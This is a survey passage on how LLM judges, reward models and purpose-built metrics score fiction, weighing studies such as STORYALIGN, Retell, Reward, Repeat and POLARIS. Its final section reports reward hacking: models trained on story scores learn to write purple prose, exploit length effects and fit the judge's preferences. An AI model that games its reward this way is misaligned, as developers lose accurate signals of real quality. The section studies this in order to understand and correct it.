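Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers ranked by quality, may be one source of the bias towards machine stories. It makes a model's own writing more predictable, and might also teach the model to reward predictable writing by others. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this with two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers released copies from successive stages of training. Each copy wrote very short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

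The models' stories became more predictable after training. Surprise per token (a word or part of a word), measured by a model from the other family, fell by 7 to 9 percent for OLMo-2 and 24 to 25 percent for Zephyr. On the best estimate, no trained judge became even one percentage point more likely to choose the more predictable story as the better one, though the data can't rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most.

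So in these two families, training doesn't seem to add much preference for predictable prose. A judge could still have that preference before this training, or prefer machine stories for another reason. No judge in the experiment was given stories from its own family, and none compared human stories with machine ones. Much larger judges might also behave differently.

Training did increase the weight judges gave to length when asked which story was more creative, and by the end of training both families also depended more on which story came first. The trained judges also failed a basic test, choosing between a story and the same words in random order. The untrained judges picked the real story 95 and 88 percent of the time, but one trained version of Zephyr picked the scrambled words 87 percent of the time, perhaps because it took "creative" to mean "unusual". When asked which text was better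 rather than more creative, every judge chose the real story at least 88 percent of the time.

To test the judges' taste more directly, the researchers also tried to find good stories that were less predictable. Raising the sampling temperature produced a story in which a map shows a river, the next line describes the river as gone for centuries, and a paragraph later somebody must have erased it. The two researchers read eight pairs of stories blind and preferred the more predictable one in six. An AI judge may therefore be right to mark down unpredictable stories if they are also incoherent.

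### Choosing between two competent texts

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested whether judges respond to more than mistakes. It introduced WritingPreferenceBench, 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, all written by language models, and excluded texts with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear failures to follow the prompt. Eleven trained annotators scored the rest for creative quality. A pair qualified only if at least two of its three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point on a four-point scale.

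Fourteen AI judges picked the preferred text 53.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Four conventional reward models, which developers train on preference data to score text quality, picked it 52.7 percent of the time. That second figure may be slightly off because two of the reward models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

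Reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing did better, averaging about 65 percent accuracy across the three models and both languages. The paper's abstract gives their accuracy as 81.8 percent, but only one model reached that, and only in English.

The researchers conclude that current training mainly teaches models to detect errors. The poor results on clean texts support this, although the texts included advertising, poetry and non-fiction as well as stories. The texts in each pair were also supposed to be similar in length, but the lengths of the preferred English texts varied about three times as much as those of the rejected ones.

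Newer judges have done only slightly better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 263 pairs from the same collection for the creative-writing part of LongJudgeBench. Average accuracy was about 58 percent, and adding a rubric made almost no difference. GPT-5.2 scored 53 percent without a rubric and 57 percent with one. The best result, 64 percent, came from the much smaller Qwen3-32B.

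Many verdicts depended on the order of the texts. When the researchers swapped the order, Kimi-K2.6 chose a different text in 10.6 percent of pairs and GPT-4o-mini did so in 78.7 percent. A judge that always picks the first text will be right exactly half the time if it is given each pair in both orders, so order effects pull accuracy towards 50 percent.

They can also hide useful judgements. DeepSeek-V4-Flash contradicted itself on 62 percent of pairs and was right 58 percent of the time overall. If it gave a valid choice every time, it must have been right on about 72 percent of the pairs where its verdict didn't change. Asking twice and discarding contradictory verdicts would make this judge more accurate but leave most pairs undecided.

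The judges were much more accurate when they had a reference answer, which stories don't have. On another part of the benchmark, where they had to decide whether the final answer to a problem was correct, a reference answer raised their average accuracy from 55 to 82 percent.

### What a score cannot rank

Some of these failures would remain even with better engineering. If two stories have the same values for everything a metric measures, the metric must give them the same score. Suppose a detective story ends with "The killer was the gardener" after ten pages of clues about muddy boots. A second version changes only the last word, to "surgeon", although the surgeon has been in Australia throughout the story. The two versions have nearly identical vocabulary, sentence length and repetition. A metric that uses only these features would score them about the same, even though only the first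 makes sense.

A metric can still work indirectly if what it measures usually correlates with the quality readers care about. In HANNA, repetition was a fair guide to coherence, probably because weak systems often repeated themselves and lost track of the story. It is much less useful for judging models that rarely repeat themselves.

Metrics that measure closeness to human writing can penalize better stories. The human-model distance (d_HM) used for the photo stories counts even an improvement on the human story as a fault. A metric that uses the average human story as its target has the same flaw, because it would reward stories for being typical rather than good. If human stories average 3 out of 5 for surprise, a machine story that scores 3 is closer to the target than a brilliant human story that scores 5.

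Readers also want different things. The experts and lay judges in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* had opposite preferences when the models were only prompted, so no single ranking can satisfy both groups. Similarly, if 60 of 100 readers prefer one story and 40 prefer the other, a metric that gives everyone the same answer can be right for at most 60 of them. Doing better would require separate scores for different readers, such as the reader profiles described earlier.

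Liu and colleagues therefore recommend developing measures of individual narrative attributes instead of looking for one benchmark of narrative quality. A developer could then see that a story is suspenseful but has weak characters, and readers could decide whether suspense or characters matter more to them.

### Where automatic scores still work

An automatic metric may be useful even if it can't identify great fiction, as long as it can reject broken stories and detect when one system is much better than another. The older comparisons provide good evidence that automatic evaluation can do this. The best metrics and AI judges ranked HANNA's systems well, and ChatGPT rated GPT-2's stories worse than human ones. When asked which of two texts was better, even the small judges in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* reliably chose a story over its scrambled words, and they chose the full story over its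 first sentence at least 95 percent of the time.

But when one of the two stories was written for a different prompt, the same judges chose the right one only 50 to 70 percent of the time. A developer could use them to screen out scrambled or unfinished text, but would need another check for stories that ignored the prompt.

The reply is also weaker when the systems are close in quality, as leading models now often are. A small difference between two models' average scores could come from a judge's bias toward longer texts or a particular style. Comparing machine stories with human ones is even riskier, because a bias toward machine writing raises only the machine stories' scores. Before relying on a judge for that comparison, researchers would need to check its scores against ratings from their intended audience, using both human stories and stories from current models.

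## Measures built for plot, emotional depth and creativity

Word-overlap scores and general-purpose judges are poor at comparing two competent stories, partly because they were not designed to measure plot, emotional depth or originality. Researchers have since built measures for these qualities. Most still use a language model to score stories, but one that is asked a narrower question or trained on stories. Few researchers have checked such a measure against readers' blind choices between human and machine stories.

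### A reward model trained on stories

In *STORYALIGN*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested existing reward models and AI judges on a new benchmark called StoryRMB. Each of its 1,133 items has a prompt, one preferred story and three others, so random guessing would find the preferred story 25 percent of the time. The researchers also grouped the items by the quality on which the preferred story stood out most, so the "creativity" column below covers only items where that quality was creativity.

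| Model | Creativity | Characterisation | Fluency | All items |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| QRM (weakest reward model) | 17.9% | 9.3% | 13.3% | 14.9% |
| ArmoRM (best existing reward model) | 48.8% | 44.2% | 56.4% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4o (best AI judge) | 63.7% | 66.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| StoryReward, based on Llama | 60.8% | 62.3% | 53.8% | 61.4% |
| StoryReward, based on Qwen | 78.8% | 71.6% | 74.2% | 75.0% |

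Four of the eight existing reward models did worse than guessing. The researchers trained their own reward model, StoryReward, in two versions on about 100,000 pairs of stories. In about 6,000 pairs, people wrote both stories and the more widely read one counted as better. Another 30,000 paired a human story with a copy that a language model had deliberately damaged, for instance by spoiling the ending. In 10,000 more, two models continued the same story, and the continuation by the model that had seen the human author's version counted as better. Language models wrote the stories in the remaining pairs and usually also judged which was better.

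The benchmark's answers also come from two sources. In 624 items, machines wrote all four stories. Four AI judges ranked them, and people then checked the ranking, or made their own if the judges disagreed strongly. The other 509 items each have one human story and three machine ones. The human story always counts as the best, so no item records a person preferring a machine story to a human one. The researchers assumed this ranking from the start and asked annotators only to confirm it. They dropped 91 of the original 600 items because the annotators were unsure.

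Existing reward models did much worse on items that included a human-written story, and Xia and colleagues conclude that these models tend to favour machine writing. One AI judging method identified the preferred story 94 percent of the time when all the stories were machine-written, but only 54 percent of the time when one was human-written.

The assumption behind the labels could produce part of this gap. Suppose blind readers would have preferred the machine story in 100 of the 509 items. A judge that matched those readers perfectly would score only about 80 percent, and its "errors" would look like a bias towards machine stories. A program that recognised human authorship would score 100 percent even if it couldn't tell a good story from a bad one. General readers have often preferred machine stories in blind tests, so there might be a fair number of such items.

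The 94 percent may also be inflated, since AI judges helped to choose the right answers. And a method that picks the human story 54 percent of the time, when choosing among four, does so more than twice as often as chance would. Stronger evidence that AI judges favour machine stories comes from studies in which people rated the same texts.

StoryReward may have learned to reward signs of human authorship. When the researchers first trained it directly on comparisons of human and machine stories, its accuracy on the benchmark stayed below 30 percent, and they suspected it had learned superficial differences in wording. The final Qwen version tended to choose stories with more very short and very long sentences than the benchmark's preferred stories had. The researchers suggest it may treat this unevenness, which is typical of human prose, as a sign of quality.

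A test without human stories gives better support for StoryReward. Annotators ranked 16 stories that Llama 3.1 70B wrote for each of about 100 prompts, and each reward model then selected the story it scored highest. StoryReward's choice ranked below another reward model's in fewer than 30 percent of comparisons. StoryReward therefore seems useful for choosing among one model's drafts, which is a different task from deciding whether a person or a machine wrote the better story.

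### Counting the stages of a plot

Liu, Muston and colleagues (2026), in *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, took their measure of plot from the literary theorist Tzvetan Todorov. In his account, a story moves through up to five stages: a stable situation, a disruption, somebody's recognition of it, an attempt to repair it and a new stable situation. The researchers call their score "narrativity". A text without a disruption gets 1. For any other text, with s different stages,

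narrativity = min(s + 1, 5)

A story needs only four stages to get a full score, so it can start in the middle of the action or end on a cliffhanger without losing points.

Counting stages doesn't show whether they make sense together, so the researchers added three ratings, each from 1 to 3, for whether the story is logically possible, whether its events connect and whether it is as complete as the original. The story's overall mark is the lowest of the three, because a story that fails on any of them is bad.

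The task was to rewrite the end of a five-sentence story after one event had changed. Three annotators, all members of the research team, rated 200 versions without knowing their source. Crowd workers wrote 50 of these, and three small models wrote 50 each. The human versions had the highest average rating on every criterion.

The annotators often disagreed for good reasons. In one story, Evan goes to buy a bicycle, forgets his money, and looks around the shop for something else he can afford. One annotator gave this the lowest mark for logic, because a person with no money can't afford anything. Another gave it the highest, assuming that Evan had left the bicycle money at home but still had his usual cash.

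The best AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, came about as close to the group as a typical member did:

| Criterion | Average annotator against the median of the other two | Gemini against the median of all three |
|---|---:|---:|
| Logical | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Connected | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Complete | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Narrativity | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.44 |

An automatic judge can agree with human annotators more closely than they agree with each other, even though researchers often call the agreement between people a "human ceiling". Suppose all the annotators share an underlying opinion of each story, but each one's ratings correlate with it at only 0.63 because of unrelated slips and quirks. Any two annotators will then correlate at about 0.63 × 0.63, or 0.40. A judge that captured the shared opinion exactly would correlate with each annotator at 0.63, well above the 0.40 that the average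 annotator reaches.

Gemini's score of 0.44 means that it could stand in for one more annotator of this kind. The score doesn't mean that Gemini judges plots better than people do, especially as the median of three people is a more stable benchmark than the median of two. It also doesn't show how other readers would respond, because the annotators had designed the criteria or worked closely with people who did.

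A causal event graph records which events cause which, instead of counting stages. In *Event Causality Is Key to Computational Story Understanding* (2024), Sun, Chao and Li had a language model identify these causal links and found that including them brought automatic quality scores closer to human ratings. In the earlier story about Mara and the biscuit tin, such a graph would link her taking the wrong tin to the shortbread on the beach, and the shortbread to her journey home. The passage about the train and the white birds would have hardly any links. However, the story never states that Mara took the wrong tin, and a model that failed to infer it would leave out the cause of everything that follows.

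### Emotional depth

The Psychological Depth Scale, which Harel-Canada and colleagues introduced in 2024, covers five qualities: authenticity, empathy, engagement, the power to provoke emotion, and narrative complexity. Five people used it to rate 97 stories, some written by Reddit users and some by language models from 2023. The reliability of their average ratings was 0.60, where 1 is perfect.

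*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) applied the scale to newer stories of 400 to 600 words. Machines wrote all of them, so the results only compare models with each other. Each of the 60 pairs had one story by a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a task before answering, and one by a model without that training. Seven undergraduates in English and psychology read every pair blind. They chose the better story on each of the five qualities and overall, with no ties allowed.

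The AI judge combined five configurations of three open models. For each quality, it used whichever had best matched the 2024 ratings. Its scores correlated at 0.64 with those ratings. This figure is probably a little high, because the researchers chose the configurations and measured the correlation on the same stories.

| Comparison | Readers' votes for the reasoning model (95% interval) | Pairs in which the judge preferred it |
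|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5, normal effort, against GPT-4o | 60.0% (43.4–77.5) | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5, high effort, against GPT-4o | 62.9% (45.7–80.8) | 20 of 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% (27.4–57.5) | 19 of 20 |

One column counts votes and the other counts pairs. If readers had split four to three for GPT-5 on every pair, GPT-5 would have won 57 percent of the votes and 100 percent of the pairs. The GPT results are therefore less contradictory than they look. The DeepSeek result is harder to explain this way, because the judge's overall preference matched the readers' majority in only 30 percent of the DeepSeek pairs.

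Sentence length partly explains the judge's behaviour. Stories with shorter sentences tended to get much higher marks for engagement (the correlation between sentence length and engagement was −0.70), and GPT-5's sentences were 6.5 words shorter on average than GPT-4o's. But the two DeepSeek models wrote sentences of almost the same length, so something else must explain the judge's preference for R1.

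The readers hardly agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.07. Their written comments suggest that many noticed similar things but valued them differently. One reader called a story "very nonsensical" and another called the same story "very cute". In a pair about a god with a humble shrine, one reader preferred the story that set out the stages of life straightforwardly, while another preferred the other story for going deeper into the god's character. All seven agreed on which of two robot stories showed more empathy, but split five to two on which was better.

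The readers' overall choice was unanimous on three pairs. The judge agreed with them on two and disagreed on the third, where every reader preferred DeepSeek-V3's story. One reader praised that story's imagery and dialogue, and wrote that R1's "takes too long to reach the prompt". The judge rated R1's story as more engaging, but none of the seven readers did. In all three pairs, only three readers thought the winning story was the more complex one, so complexity can't explain their agreement.

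The researchers cite the unanimous pairs as evidence that readers could still recognise a clear difference in quality. This evidence is fairly weak because seven people choosing at random would all agree on about one pair in 60, and three such pairs could easily be luck. The comments on those pairs are more convincing because they identify particular strengths and faults.

The table gives figures from the November version of the study. The September version reported the same percentages but narrower intervals, which made GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o statistically significant. The November analysis made more allowance for differences between readers, and the lead was no longer significant. The comparison with the 2024 ratings also changed. The September version compared an alpha of about 0.72 for the original scale with 0.07 for the new pairs. The November version compares the reliability of five-person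 averages, which fell from 0.60 to about 0.27. Agreement still dropped considerably, but less than the September figures suggested.

### Following suspense and humour through a story

In *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) divided stories into short segments and had GPT-5.4-mini score each one from 0 to 100 for suspense or humour, based on the text up to that point. The resulting curve can show whether tension builds or stays flat, which a single suspense score can't.

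For humour, they used transcripts of stand-up comedy. One comedian complains that his child's maths homework uses a longer method to reach the same answer. He spends a segment on the setup, then compares the method to telling a visitor who knocks at the front door to come in through the back. An ordinary model continuing the same routine put a punchline in nearly every segment. Its average humour score might be high, but the audience would have no time to anticipate a joke.

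The researchers checked the curves against ten native English speakers. When two scores were less than 10 points apart, people could barely tell the difference. In a second test, five people read a human continuation and two machine ones, then chose the machine version whose suspense or humour rose and fell more like the human version's. The researchers used only cases in which the model's scores for the two machine versions differed by more than 20 points. The scores matched the majority's choice in 82.5 percent of suspense cases and 72.2 percent of humour cases. Agreement would presumably be lower on closer cases.

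Li and colleagues also used the curves to guide writing. They trained one model to predict the next score in a human story, had another write six versions of the next segment, and kept the version whose score was closest to the prediction. This reduced the distance from the human curve by 12 to 35 percent. The largest starting distance they report is about 15 points, so the improvement was about five points at most. Readers might not notice a difference of that size in a single segment.

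GPT-5.4-mini both selected the segments and measured the final result, so any quirk in its scoring would help the system look successful. No readers compared the finished stories for quality. The researchers also accept that there is no single ideal curve, and a story could follow a different curve from the human original's and be just as good.

### AI judges and the 14 creativity tests

In 2023, Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested whether language models could replace their experts by having the models apply the 14 yes/no creativity tests to the same 48 stories. The models could write a plausible reason for each answer, but none of the models' answers correlated positively with the experts'.

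Later researchers have made judging easier in two ways. *CreativityPrism* kept only the tests on which experts agreed reasonably well. This gives a judge a more reliable target but leaves out coherence, which readers may care about a great deal. *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) had the judge compare each story with a high-quality reference text, and reports closer agreement with people. But the judge may give higher scores to stories that resemble the reference and lower scores to original ones.

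Judges may also share a narrow idea of creativity. In the experiment with five-sentence stories, they tended to give unusual stories lower scores. More detailed questions won't fix this if a judge applies the same narrow idea to every answer.

### Training a model to raise its score

Developers can use a story score to train a model as well as to test it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several stories for each prompt, and training makes it more likely to write like the ones that scored highest. Any weakness in the score then matters more, because the model can learn to exploit it.

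*Retell, Reward, Repeat* rewarded three small models for the number of Todorov's stages in their stories. All three then averaged higher on narrativity (4.73 to 4.90) than the crowd workers' stories (4.72). They still scored lower than the crowd workers on the overall mark, which takes the lowest of the three quality ratings (2.43 to 2.55, against 2.81). A model's stories can therefore score higher than human ones on a measure of plot and still make less sense.

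Training on the stage count helped. In a blind comparison of 50 pairs of stories, a fourth member of the team preferred the version of Llama trained this way to one fine-tuned on human examples 72 percent of the time. Yet the fine-tuned version had the higher narrativity score on these stories, so ranking by the stage count alone would have favored the version the reader liked less.

The fine-tuned model often got its high count by copying the original ending. In one story, the changed event is a plane crash that kills Kimmy and everyone else on board, but the model's version continues with the passengers eager to see museums and ends with Kimmy "very excited".

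In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write much longer stories. Gemini 3 Flash scored each attempt on a detailed rubric that added points for qualities such as character depth and a distinctive voice, and subtracted points for faults such as over-explanation and predictable plots. The researchers also included a human-written story in each group of attempts as an example of good writing.

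The researchers had to correct the score when models learned to exploit it. They added a penalty for purple prose after models rewarded for the rubric's positive qualities began to write it. They also scaled the reward by length, because short stories got inflated marks for having fewer sentences in which the judge could find a fault.

A separate judge, GPT-5.4, scored the stories on the rubric. The model's average rose from 18.5 to 52.1, while human stories averaged 68.7. GPT-5.4 gave its own stories 72.4, but this is weak evidence that they were better than the human ones.

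In a blind test, two annotators then rated texts by three models, using 60 samples from other benchmarks. Counting ties as half a win, POLARIS beat the original model 67.5 percent of the time, with a 95 percent interval of 55 to 80 percent. Training on the score therefore produced an improvement people could see. Against Qwen3.5-27B, which is three times its size, POLARIS won 51.2 percent of the time, effectively a draw.

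On the automatic rubric, POLARIS had clearly beaten the larger Qwen3.5-27B, averaging 52.1 to its 42.8. In head-to-head comparisons judged by Gemini 3 Flash, which had also provided the training reward, the two models' ratings imply that POLARIS would win about 68 percent of the time. The annotators read different prompts, including some that didn't ask for a story, so their results aren't directly comparable with the automatic scores. But the gap between the human and automatic results is what we would expect if POLARIS had learned Gemini's preferences as well as how to write better.

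The annotators' comments support this interpretation. They praised the model's distinctive voice and how closely it followed the prompts, but found some of the prose heavy with jargon and too "try hard". They also noticed contradictory details and confusing transitions. The rubric already penalized overwrought language and incoherence, and Rajendhran and colleagues had trained the model to avoid both.
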